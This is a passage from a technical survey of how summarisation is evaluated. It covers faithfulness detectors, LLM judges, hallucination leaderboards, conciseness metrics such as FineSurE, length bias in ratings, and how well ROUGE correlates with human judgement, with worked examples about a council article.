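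Atasoy and colleagues found further evidence of errors in older labels. They compared the labels in QAGS-C and SummEval with those produced by GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then had two people re-examine disputed cases. When both models disagreed with the original label, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases on QAGS-C and 55 of 63 on SummEval. However, the adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the models' explanations before deciding, which probably made them more likely to agree with the models. The original labels are still likely to contain many mistakes, but a blind review would give a better estimate of how many.

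### Entailment models

Entailment models automate the annotator's task of checking whether the source supports the summary. A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For faithfulness, the premise comes from the source and the hypothesis from the summary.

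**FactCC** (2020) is a version of BERT trained on artificial examples, which its developers made by altering text automatically. For instance, they swapped names or inserted negations to create inconsistent examples, and paraphrased text to create consistent ones. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, FactCC beat general NLI models on summaries that stay close to the source's wording. However, the errors that real summarisers make are often less clear-cut than these artificial ones.

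**SummaC** (2022) deals with a mismatch of length, since NLI models mostly learn from pairs of single sentences and an article is much longer. It splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair. In its simpler version, the score is

$$\text{SummaC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\ e(x_i, y_j)$$

where e(xᵢ, yⱼ) is the probability that source sentence xᵢ entails summary sentence yⱼ, and n is the number of summary sentences. Each summary sentence gets the score of its best match in the source. A second version replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the probabilities for that sentence.

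Suppose the article contains "The council met in the town hall on Monday" and "Members voted to approve a new bridge", and the NLI model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Source sentence | A | B | C, first sentence | C, second sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The council met in the town hall on Monday | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Members voted to approve a new bridge | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
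| Maximum | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

A scores 0.01, B scores 0.90 and C scores 0.725. The method catches A's false verb, which ROUGE barely penalised. But it also penalises C for combining the vote from one source sentence with the day from another, which good summaries often have to do.

**AlignScore** (2023) compares the summary with longer chunks of the source, so it can combine information from neighbouring sentences. Its larger version has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks. **MiniCheck** (2024) was trained on far fewer examples, written for the purpose by a large language model, and its largest version has 7 billion parameters. **HHEM**, from the company Vectara, scores a summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. The company keeps most details of HHEM's training confidential.

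Lamsiyah and colleagues list the usual failures of entailment models. The models are less accurate on kinds of text missing from their training data, they penalise unfamiliar paraphrases and combinations of facts, and their yes-or-no output doesn't show where an error is or how serious it is.

How well these models agree with people therefore varies a great deal by material. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared 14 metrics on seven datasets and found that a version of SummaC agreed best with human ratings of factual consistency, with a Kendall's τ of 0.65 on SummEval and 0.70 on scientific papers. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), which studied summaries of clinical trials for different audiences, an entailment score had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with human faithfulness ratings on 51 summaries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same score averaged only 0.16 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.25 for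 Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Faithful by Design* interprets these values as weak grounding in the trial records. Because the correlation is so low, they may equally well reflect how far a summary for patients has to depart from a technical record's wording.

### Question generation and answering

Another family of metrics turns the summary into a quiz about the source:

1. A program picks out possible answers in the summary, usually names and noun phrases.
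2. A language model writes a question for each, such as "What did councillors vote for?" from B, with the answer "the bridge".
3. A question-answering model answers the question from the source alone.
4. The program compares the two answers and averages the results over all the questions.

FEQA and QAGS, both from 2020, established the question-answering method. FEQA compares answers by the words they share, so "councillors" and "the council" count as different. QAFactEval (2022) uses a trained model for that comparison and improves the other steps too, which raised its result on the SummaC benchmark by 14%. QuestEval (2021) gives some questions more weight than others.

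The questions and answers give a readable trace of each suspected error, but every step can fail. For example, Summary A's noun phrases yield the questions "Who rejected the new bridge on Monday?", "What did the council reject on Monday?" and "When did the council reject the new bridge?" An accurate answering model would mark all three as unanswerable from the article. A less accurate one would return "the council", "a new bridge" and "Monday", which all match the summary, and A would get a perfect score. The program selected only noun phrases as answers, so no question tested the false verb, "rejected".

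Lamsiyah and colleagues nevertheless consider question-based metrics the most effective for measuring factual consistency. The two large 2025 comparisons discussed below do little to test that view because neither includes a question-based metric.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the source, the summary and instructions. The simplest prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 5. Others ask for a yes-or-no verdict, often after written reasoning. Atasoy and colleagues had their judges write a reason and then quote the shortest unsupported phrase, or answer "none", which also shows a reader where to look. The most detailed approach uses one prompt to split the summary into claims and another to check each claim. The formula for supported units then applies directly. FineSurE, which also scores conciseness, has the judge check the summary sentence by sentence.

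A single rating is easy to obtain but hard to interpret. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) studied how two small judge models, Themis and Prometheus, produce a rating internally. They had GPT-4o insert a fixed number of errors of eight types into summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. Four types affected readability, such as spelling mistakes and wrong tenses, and four affected content, such as swapped names and changed numbers. They then ran a judge on the corrupted summary while replacing its internal values at one layer with those from the clean summary. If the rating recovers, that layer carries information about the error.

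Both judges have 32 layers. Layers below about the fifteenth detect the error and move this information to the position where the judge will output its rating. Later layers convert it into a number, and the rating forms abruptly at layer 25 or 26. This is some evidence that the judges respond to the error itself, rather than only assigning a typical score to a typical text.

The ratings are less reassuring because they do not always separate factual errors from minor ones. Themis tends to give a 2 to summaries with a swapped name or a reversed meaning, a 3 to those with a changed number, a changed date or a spelling mistake, and a 4 to those with a wrong tense. Prometheus tends to give a 1 for swapped names and reversed meanings but a 4 for most other errors. A developer who sees a 3 from Themis therefore cannot tell whether the summary contains a false figure or a typing error. Vasava and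 Jiang kept only the summaries whose rating changed after the corruption, so their results do not show how often the judges miss an error or how well their ratings agree with people's.

The wording of the prompt can also affect a judge's accuracy. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tried two prompts for judging whole summaries on four datasets. With the larger Qwen-2.5 model as judge, average accuracy was 67.4% with one prompt and 75.3% with the other. For GPT-4o, the difference was less than one percentage point.

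### How well detectors agree with people

When most summaries are faithful, plain accuracy overstates how well a detector works. In Atasoy and colleagues' study, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched 87% to 89% of SummEval's labels, but only 18.4% of those summaries are labelled unfaithful, so a program that called every summary faithful would be right 81.6% of the time. Tamber and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unfaithful summaries that the detector flags and the share of faithful ones that it accepts, so that guessing scores 50%.

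Their hardest dataset, FaithBench, has 75 articles, each summarised by ten language models. The articles were chosen because they were the ones on which HHEM, GPT-4o and other detectors disagreed most. Human annotators labelled problems in the summaries as "unwanted", "questionable" or "benign". Benign problems are additions that are true but missing from the article, like the year 2016 in the Goldsmith example. The test used only the summaries labelled "unwanted" or free of problems.

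| Detector or judge | Four datasets, whole summary | Four datasets, claim by claim | FaithBench, whole summary | FaithBench, claim by claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HHEM-2.1 (open version) | 65.8% | 67.1% | 52.6% | 66.7% |
| AlignScore (large) | 58.3% | 65.2% | 50.3% | 62.8% |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 73.5% | 71.2% | 55.7% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 76.6% | 73.0% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| o3-mini (high) | 75.0% | 72.1% | 68.8% | 67.4% |

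On whole FaithBench summaries, AlignScore did no better than guessing. HHEM's result is partly due to the dataset favouring articles that gave HHEM trouble. Even so, the best of these metrics misses many errors.

Newer models do better, though on a different test. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on 12 datasets, several of them for summarisation, in which the checker judges one claim at a time. Other researchers had already cleaned up ambiguous examples (9.1% of the original data) and wrong labels (6.6%). The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for detecting faithful and unfaithful claims. AlignScore averaged 75.6, GPT-4o 76.1, MiniCheck 80.7 and GPT-5.2 86.1.

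FaithLens, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 86.4. Si and colleagues trained it with SFT and then with GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts and explanations that helped a copy of Llama without this training reach the correct verdict. Checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2, so it is practical to check every summary from every fine-tuned model. That would be hard to afford with a large judge model.

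The scores behind these averages differ widely between datasets. AlignScore scored 45.7 on claims from CNN/DailyMail summaries and 68.0 on XSum, while FaithLens scored 84.9 and 79.0. A developer deciding how far to trust a detector should look for its score on text like their own, because the average may be a poor guide.

When comparing summarisation models, it matters more whether a detector ranks them correctly. Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten models in FaithBench by their human-labelled hallucinations and compared the result with Vectara's HHEM leaderboard. Of the 45 pairs of models, 16 were in the opposite order, giving a Kendall's τ of about 0.3. This is lower than the 0.62 that *References Matter* found between ROUGE-L rankings based on different references. The two figures come from different models and texts and measure different things, but using the source text is clearly not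 enough to make a metric's faithfulness ranking reliable.

### Better examples, more judges and finer units

Tamber and colleagues improved on this with FaithJudge, an LLM judge whose prompt includes other summaries of the same article and human annotations of their errors. With nine annotated summaries in the prompt and o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%, and the judge put only six of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order. It still missed 74 of the 396 summaries that contained unwanted hallucinations. The method needs human annotations for every article in the test set, so developers can use it on a fixed benchmark but not on new articles.

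Combining several judges to cancel out their individual errors has produced uneven gains. On FaithBench, a majority vote of four models with FaithJudge's prompt reached 80.2%, less than o3-mini alone, though voting did help on some other datasets. Judges that make the same mistake will outvote one that gets the case right. Agreement between two different metrics is probably more useful as a filter for training data, which is how Ye and colleagues use it, because a developer can discard the cases on which the metrics disagree.

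Checking a summary claim by claim helps the smaller detectors most. In the table above, it raised HHEM's balanced accuracy on FaithBench by 14 points and AlignScore's by more than 12. The large judges did slightly worse with claims than with whole summaries, although their prompts also differed. In Si and colleagues' tests, where each example was already a short claim, splitting the claims further with GPT-4.1 changed the average score of the ten models by at most half a point.

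Checking more sentences also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. The most accurate judge in Zhang and colleagues' study of averaging misjudged 10% to 14% of sentences. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful sentences, and its mistakes are independent, the strict rule fails 57% of faithful eight-sentence summaries. The mean over sentences is less sensitive to these mistakes, but also to real errors.

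### Copied text

The safest way to get a high faithfulness score is to copy. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model which reproduces some or all of the article technically avoids hallucination. Entailment models also penalise unfamiliar paraphrases, so a detector is more likely to reject B by mistake than a sentence copied from the article, even though both are equally faithful. If fine-tuning makes a model copy more, its faithfulness score can therefore rise because the model makes fewer real errors or because the detector raises fewer false alarms, and the score does not distinguish between the two. This is a particular danger when developers train a model on the score itself.

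A summary can mislead even when every sentence is copied from the source. Suppose an article reads "The mayor called the bridge unsafe. Engineers later found no defects." A summary containing only the first sentence scores 1 by every method described here, but it gives the reader the wrong impression. Copying can also change who a pronoun refers to. If a summary puts "He was arrested on Monday" after a sentence about the mayor, but in the article "he" was a protester, the summary is false even though each sentence is an exact copy. A checker that reads the whole summary at once might detect the pronoun error, but one that compares isolated sentences with the source will not. Neither will detect the misleading omission in the bridge example unless its instructions treat such omissions as errors.

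Checking against the source alone can also put human writers at a disadvantage. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reports that human-written summaries of science news scored below the average of five language models when checkers could use only the source, but recovered when checkers could also use outside knowledge. The task invited writers to explain technical terms, and the explanations were not in the papers. This reversal did not occur on the other four datasets. The lower score on science news is correct under a strict definition of faithfulness, but a developer could misread it as a sign of careless writing.

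### Long sources and dialogue

Long sources are difficult for any checker because the evidence for a sentence may be scattered or far from the passage that best matches it. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that entailment and question-based metrics, the strongest types in an earlier comparison of 12 metrics, were less reliable on longer inputs.

When the source is a conversation, a checker also has to work out who said what. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that models were about 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate at detecting wrong names and other entities in dialogue summaries than in answers to questions. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, the effect depended on the detector. AlignScore's balanced accuracy on whole summaries fell from 72.7% on older news summaries to 57.4% on meeting summaries, while that of MiniCheck's largest version fell from 79.9% to 78.8%,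 and GPT-4o with its better prompt gained a point. A developer fine-tuning a model on SAMSum's chats has good reason to prefer a large judge to a small entailment model.

### Hallucination rates of recent models

Vectara runs a public leaderboard of hallucination rates. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and sport. Vectara instructs the models not to make inferences or use outside knowledge, and to keep each summary within 20% of the article's length. It then scores each summary with its commercial version of HHEM. Refusals do not count as hallucinations, so the leaderboard also shows how often each model answered.

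When Vectara introduced this version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. The larger and newer Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. All of these models have since had successors. The results show that a model's general ability is a poor predictor of its rate. Stronger models may draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids, but the rates alone cannot confirm this explanation. Rates were also higher for longer and more complex articles, though part of that increase could come from errors by HHEM, which did all the checking. Vectara sells HHEM, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

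Liu and colleagues tested five newer models in 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using human raters and LLM judges. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what wrote it. Human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than those of all five models on both faithfulness and informativeness. The LLM judges, none of which scored its own summaries, also preferred the human-written ones on these two qualities. These ratings are for whole summaries and may be subject to the averaging that Zhang and colleagues describe, so they cannot be converted into a hallucination rate.

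Any measured rate also includes the detector's own mistakes. If h is the true share of unfaithful summaries, s the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of faithful summaries that it flags wrongly, then

$$\text{measured rate} = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

On FaithBench, FaithJudge caught 81% of unfaithful summaries (s = 0.81) and wrongly flagged 13% of faithful ones (f = 0.13). A model that is truly unfaithful in 5% of its summaries would therefore have a measured rate of 16.7%, and one with a true rate of 10% would have a measured rate of 20.1%. FaithBench is unusually hard, so false alarms should be rarer on ordinary articles, but they may not be equally rare for both models. Suppose the model with the 10% rate mostly copies from the source, and the detector wrongly flags only 5% of its faithful summaries. Its measured rate would drop to 12.6%. If the other model paraphrases and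 its measured rate stays at 16.7%, the copying model would appear more faithful despite producing twice as many unfaithful summaries.

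## Measuring conciseness

Summary C of the council article ("The council approved the new bridge on Monday. Members met in the town hall.") is faithful but padded, so a measure of conciseness should score it lower than the same summary without its second sentence. A word count does this, but it would score a summary that kept only the second sentence better still, because that sentence is shorter than the first.

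### Counting words

Researchers often relate the word count to the length of the source:

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{words in the summary}}{\text{words in the source}}$$

If the council article has 200 words, C's ratio is 0.07. "Members met in the town hall" has a ratio of 0.03, so it looks more than twice as concise, although it contains only the padding. The ratio also depends on the length of the source. If the article gains 200 words of background, the ratio of the same summary C drops to 0.035. Ratios are therefore comparable only for summaries of the same texts.

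A brevity function stops rewarding cuts once a summary is short enough. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits*, use one with two thresholds:

$$f(x) = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{b - x}{b - a}\right)\right)$$

where x is the summary's length in tokens, a is the lower threshold and b the upper one. A summary of up to a tokens scores 1, one of b tokens or more scores 0, and the score falls steadily in between. With thresholds of 8 and 20 (counting words, for simplicity), B scores 1 and C scores 0.5. With thresholds of 15 and 30, both score 1, so the result depends heavily on a choice that the developer makes in advance.

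An empty summary also scores 1, so the function should be used with another metric. Li and colleagues paired it with ROUGE-L to compare 100 prompts for summarising XSum articles, and found a clear trade-off between the two scores. One of their methods searches for the prompt with the highest ROUGE-L among those whose average brevity reaches a set minimum. A developer could choose between fine-tuned models in the same way. This method rules out empty summaries but not false ones. Summary A, which falsely says the council rejected the bridge, has the maximum brevity score and the highest ROUGE-L of the three.

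Some unneeded length comes from repetition. A program can measure it as the share of bigrams that repeat an earlier one:

$$\text{redundancy} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different bigrams}}{\text{number of bigrams}}$$

C scores zero for redundancy because its padding is new information. The summary "The council approved the new bridge. Councillors voted for it" also scores zero, although its second sentence paraphrases the first. Comparing sentences by meaning might detect the paraphrase, but it would not detect C's padding.

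### FineSurE

To recognise padding, a measure needs some record of what matters in the source. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, use a list of key-facts for this. Their method has three steps:

1. **Extraction.** People write the key-facts, each with at most two or three entities. If no such list exists, a language model splits the reference summary into at most 16 key-facts.
2. **Matching.** A language model receives the key-facts and the summary's numbered sentences. For each key-fact, it answers whether a reader could infer it from the summary and, if so, gives the numbers of the relevant sentences.
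3. **Scoring.** A program calculates

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{key-facts matched to a sentence}}{\text{all key-facts}}, \qquad \text{conciseness} = \frac{\text{sentences matched to a key-fact}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

FineSurE checks faithfulness with a separate prompt.

Suppose the council article has two key-facts: "The council approved the bridge" and "The council approved the bridge on Monday". The table gives the scores for A, B and C, followed by three summaries that each get a misleading score on at least one measure.

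| Summary | Words | Brevity (8 and 20) | Completeness | Conciseness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: The council rejected the new bridge on Monday. | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: Councillors voted for the bridge. | 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| C: The council approved the new bridge on Monday. Members met in the town hall. | 14 | 0.50 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Members met in the town hall. | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The council approved the new bridge on Monday. Councillors voted for it. | 12 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
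| The council, whose members met in the town hall, approved the new bridge on Monday. | 15 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |

B, which ROUGE-L ranks last, scores 1 for conciseness, while C scores 1/2 because of its second sentence. The last two rows show that a summary can score 1 without being concise. Every sentence that supports a key-fact counts as useful, so a summary could state the approval five times and still score 1. The metric counts whole sentences, so moving C's padding into a subordinate clause raises the score from 1/2 to 1, even though it makes the summary one word longer. A one-sentence summary, which is the usual length in XSum, can only score 0 or 1.

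A's conciseness of 0 is odd too, because its problem is a false verb, not padding. The score also depends on the wording of the key-facts. If the second one were "The council took its decision on Monday", A would match it and score 1/2 for completeness and 1 for conciseness. An example in *FineSurE* has the same weakness. Two of the three sentences in a summary about holidays in Bulgaria carry key-facts, but only one of the three is free of factual errors. A high conciseness score therefore means little without a faithfulness score.

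### Where the key-facts come from

When a language model extracts the key-facts from the reference summary, conciseness still depends on what the reference's writer chose to include. It no longer depends on the reference's wording, which is an improvement on ROUGE. If the council reference had mentioned the town hall, C would score 1. The SAMSum reference about the wedding planner has a second sentence on how good the tagliatelle are, so a summary that mentions the pasta would get credit for it.

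Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) built the key-fact lists in *UniSumEval* without depending on any one reference writer. They had GPT-4-turbo propose key-facts for 225 texts from nine domains, and removed those that at least two of three other models disagreed with. Annotators then checked whether each remaining key-fact was correct, relevant and important given the source, and kept 2,509 of 2,673. However, the annotators were judging lists written by models, so an important fact that was missing could easily stay missing.

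The models proposed an average of 8 key-facts for short texts and 14 for long ones. A longer list also makes every summarisation model look more concise, because any given sentence is more likely to carry a key-fact. Conciseness scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same key-facts.

### Agreement with people

Song, Su and colleagues tested FineSurE on REALSumm, a collection of CNN/DailyMail summaries by 25 systems. People had written the key-facts and marked which ones each summary contained. The table shows correlations with the scores from these human labels, first for individual summaries and then for the ranking of systems. G-Eval is an LLM judge that rates a summary from 1 to 5, here prompted to rate completeness or conciseness directly.

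| Method | Completeness, summaries | Completeness, systems | Conciseness, summaries | Conciseness, systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| G-Eval | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| G-Eval, given the key-facts | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| FineSurE, key-facts from people | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| FineSurE, key-facts from GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.91 |

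FineSurE ranks systems well but is only moderately reliable for scoring a single summary's conciseness, probably in part because summaries have few sentences. In a four-sentence summary, one wrong match changes the conciseness score by 25 percentage points.

The test is also easier than it looks, because the human scores come from applying FineSurE's own formulas to people's key-fact labels. The correlations therefore show that GPT-4 matches facts to summaries much as people do, but not that readers would call the high-scoring summaries concise. A reader would notice the repetition and the overloaded sentence in the last two rows of the council table, but these formulas would miss both even with perfect labels.

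Matching is difficult for people too. In *UniSumEval*, annotators' agreement on which sentences contain which key-facts averaged 0.58 on Krippendorff's α, which, like κ, corrects for chance. It ranged from 0.80 for how-to articles to 0.41 for medical papers. Lee and colleagues also found that automatic evaluators perform worse on conciseness than on faithfulness or completeness.

### The trade-off with completeness

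Models often rank differently on completeness and conciseness. On 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, Song, Su and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo scored 63.9% for completeness and 60.6% for conciseness, while GPT-4o scored 50.6% and 72.7%.

Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, trained models to favour one or the other on request. The prompt asks for completeness, conciseness or a balance. For each source, training uses 15 candidate summaries with FineSurE scores, sorted from best to worst, and the main part of the loss is

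$$L = \sum_{k}\sum_{j>k}\max\big(0,\ s_j - s_k + \lambda\,(j-k)\big)$$

where s_k is the model's average log-probability per token for the k-th best candidate. The loss is zero only if every better candidate is more probable than every worse one, by a margin λ for each place between them.

The ranking of candidate summaries depends on the prompt. When the prompt asks for conciseness, a candidate's score is its total (completeness + conciseness) minus δ times (completeness − conciseness). With δ = 0.1, a candidate with completeness 0.9 and conciseness 0.1 scores 0.92, while one with completeness 0.1 and conciseness 0.9 scores 1.08, although both have a total of 1. Two more terms in the loss reward the model when its own summary has a high total and the requested balance between completeness and conciseness.

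The table compares Llama 3.1 (8B) before and after this training with two other models. SummLLaMA is a Llama 3 model of the same size that Song, Yun and colleagues trained on LLM-generated scores.

| Model | Asked for completeness: completeness / conciseness | Asked for conciseness: completeness / conciseness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.73 / 0.52 | 0.57 / 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 after score ranking | 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.52 / 0.92 |
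| SummLLaMA | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.99 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.88 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.82 |

Every model writes less complete summaries when prompted to be concise. SummLLaMA's summaries are more concise than complete even when it is prompted for completeness. The trained Llama gains 0.28 in conciseness and loses 0.20 in completeness.

These averages exaggerate the trade-off because they leave out summaries with perfect scores on both measures. Such summaries made up 19% of the trained Llama's output when the prompt asked for completeness and 31% when it asked for conciseness. Going by the published proportions, completeness falls by only about 0.10 when they are included, while conciseness still rises by about 0.23. On short sources, a model can often cut padding without losing much completeness.

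Liu, Ding and Henao also report a correlation of −0.85 between the two scores, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. They calculated it after removing perfect summaries and keeping only those with at least one score above 0.9. Among the remaining summaries, those with a high score on one measure will usually have a lower score on the other, whatever the relationship in the full data. With a threshold of 0.5, the correlation was −0.04.

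ROUGE barely reflected the differences in conciseness. With the balanced prompt, the original Llama, the trained Llama and SummLLaMA all had a ROUGE-1 of 0.27, but their conciseness scores were 0.69, 0.85 and 0.97. The trained Llama and SummLLaMA had both learned from scores of this kind, so some of their lead may come from learning to score well on FineSurE.

### Ratings and the preference for length

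An LLM judge can rate conciseness without using key-facts, but its ratings can reverse FineSurE's ranking. Liu, Ding and Henao used both methods, with the judge rating summaries from 1 to 5. With the balanced prompt, GPT-4o was rated 4.15 and SummLLaMA 3.82, but their FineSurE scores were 0.62 and 0.97. Switching the trained Llama from the completeness prompt to the conciseness prompt raised its FineSurE score from 0.64 to 0.92, but its rating only from 3.87 to 3.90. The judge's ratings may reflect general writing quality, or FineSurE may overrate models trained on its scores. Liu, Ding and Henao did not ask people which summaries were more concise, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

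People's ratings have a problem of their own. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, had crowd workers rate CNN/DailyMail summaries by 12 fine-tuned models from 1 to 5 under three conditions. Across the models, the correlation between average rating and average length was

- 0.83 when raters saw only the summary and said how much they liked it,
- 0.88 when they also saw the article and judged whether the summary covered its important information,
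- −0.55 when they compared the summary with the reference instead.

Longer summaries can contain more of the important information, so the second figure alone would not show a bias. The first is stronger evidence, because those raters had no article to check the content against. Ratings from the first two conditions also correlated at 0.93, which suggests that the article made little difference. Among the raters with enough data to check, a person's rating with the article was closer to their own rating without it (0.40) than to other people's ratings with it (0.19).

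Length does not fully explain the ratings. In a smaller comparison, GPT-3 and an older model, BART, both averaged 69.5 words, but raters who saw the article gave GPT-3 3.76 and BART 3.52. The reference summaries were the shortest, at 55 words, and were rated lowest, at 2.94. A developer who relies on such ratings could easily conclude that a model summarises better than its references when its higher score comes partly from writing longer summaries.

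The evidence on LLM judges is less direct. In Liu, Ding and Henao's tests, GPT-4o's summaries were rated 4.09 for completeness and 4.00 for conciseness when the prompt asked for completeness, and 3.29 and 4.14 when it asked for conciseness. Adding the two ratings favours the fuller summaries, by 8.09 to 7.43. On FineSurE the totals are almost equal, at 1.29 and 1.27. These results don't prove that the judge rewards length itself, but it deducts very little for it, so training a model on such ratings would encourage longer summaries.

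### Controlling for length

One remedy is to put a price on extra words. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues split each reference into small facts, much like key-facts, and multiplied the share that a summary contains by a penalty:

$$\text{penalised score} = \exp\!\left(\min\!\left(0,\ \frac{1 - |s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)\right) \times \frac{\text{matched facts}}{\text{all facts}}$$

where |s| and |r| are the lengths of the summary and the reference in words. They set α to 2 because this almost removed the correlation between score and length. C has 14 words against the reference's 8, so its score drops from 1 to 0.69. B is shorter than the reference and keeps its 0.5.

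The penalty can change a comparison considerably. Summaries from the model GSum averaged 78 words and contained 44.5% of the facts, while those from GLOBAL averaged 56 words and contained 36.4%. After the penalty, the models scored 34.9 and 34.1. Their ROUGE-1 scores were also nearly the same, at 45.5 and 45.2, even though GSum's summaries were 40% longer. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues recommend treating length as a separate aspect of quality, which seems right, because the penalty applies equally to useful and useless extra words.

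Researchers can also compare only summaries of similar length. Liu, Ding and Henao tested their trained Llama by showing people pairs of summaries with the same number of sentences and asking which was more complete. The answers matched the prompts 85% of the time, so the model had not merely added sentences, though it could still have written longer ones.

A stricter option is to fix the length during generation. Large models can take a word limit in the prompt, though they may not keep to it. *Progress Ratio Embeddings* (Botcazou, Amghar and colleagues, 2025) builds the target length into BART. At each step, the model receives a signal that depends on t/l, where t is the number of tokens written so far and l is the target length. With l set to each reference's length, the average length error on CNN/DailyMail fell from 19.2 tokens to 0.5.

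On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L rose from 40.9 to 42.2 at the same time, but on XSum it fell from 37.3 to 36.4. The gain is not clear evidence of better summaries, because the model had information about the reference that it would not have in use. To compare fine-tuned models fairly, a developer should give them all the same target length, chosen without looking at the references.

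## How well ROUGE agrees with human judgement

A metric with known faults can still rank models correctly if the faults affect every model about equally. Researchers test whether this is true of ROUGE by comparing its scores with people's ratings of summaries from several models. The published correlations range from slightly negative to almost perfect. Much of that variation depends on what the raters were asked and how much the models differed in quality.

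### Whole models and single summaries

System-level agreement is whether a metric orders whole models as people do. Summary-level agreement is whether it orders different models' summaries of the same article as people do. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, define the two as

$$r_{\text{sys}} = K\big(\bar{\mathbf{m}},\ \bar{\mathbf{h}}\big), \qquad r_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\big(\mathbf{m}_i,\ \mathbf{h}_i\big)$$

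where **m**ᵢ lists the metric's scores for every model's summary of article i, **h**ᵢ lists the human scores, and the bars mark each model's average over all n articles. K is a correlation coefficient, such as Kendall's τ. Without ties, τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so a τ of 0.5 means that the metric and the raters agree on 75% of pairs.

Suppose people rate two models, P and Q, on three articles, and two metrics, M and N, score the same summaries:

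| | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People: P | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| People: Q | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Metric M: P | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Metric M: Q | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Metric N: P | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Metric N: Q | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

M gives P the higher average, as people do, so its system-level τ is 1. But it scores P higher on only one of the three articles, so its summary-level τ is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or −0.33. N agrees with people on two of the three articles, which gives a summary-level τ of 0.33. But its error on the third is large enough to reverse the averages, so its system-level τ is −1.

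A real metric's agreement with human scores can differ almost as much between the summary and system levels. Bhandari and colleagues tested MoverScore, which compares word vectors much as BERTScore does, on 11 extractive models. Its correlation with human scores was 0.74 for single summaries and 0.05 for whole models. A developer choosing between two fine-tuned models needs system-level agreement, while summary-level agreement matters for choosing the best of several summaries of one article.

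### Agreement on faithfulness

Maynez and colleagues compared ROUGE with human judgements of faithfulness on 500 XSum articles. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in each reference summary and in summaries by four models. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word in common. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and web searches to check whether the models' hallucinations were true.

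| Summaries | ROUGE-L | Faithful | Faithful or true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| See and colleagues' model, which can copy words | 23.8 | 24.7% | 27.3% |
| Narayan and colleagues' model | 25.8 | 21.5% | 26.9% |
| Model with no pretraining | 24.7 | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| The same kind of model, starting from BERT's weights | 31.3 | 26.9% | 34.7% |
| Reference summaries | – | 23.1% | – |

The most faithful model also had the highest ROUGE-L score, by more than five points. ROUGE-L ranked four of the six pairs of models in the same order as the annotators did. Both exceptions involved See and colleagues' model, which was last on ROUGE-L but second on faithfulness. The ROUGE differences among the three weaker models were not statistically significant, so their order on ROUGE means little. For single summaries, ROUGE-L's rank correlation with faithfulness was only 0.16, compared with 0.19 for BERTScore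 and 0.43 for an entailment model.

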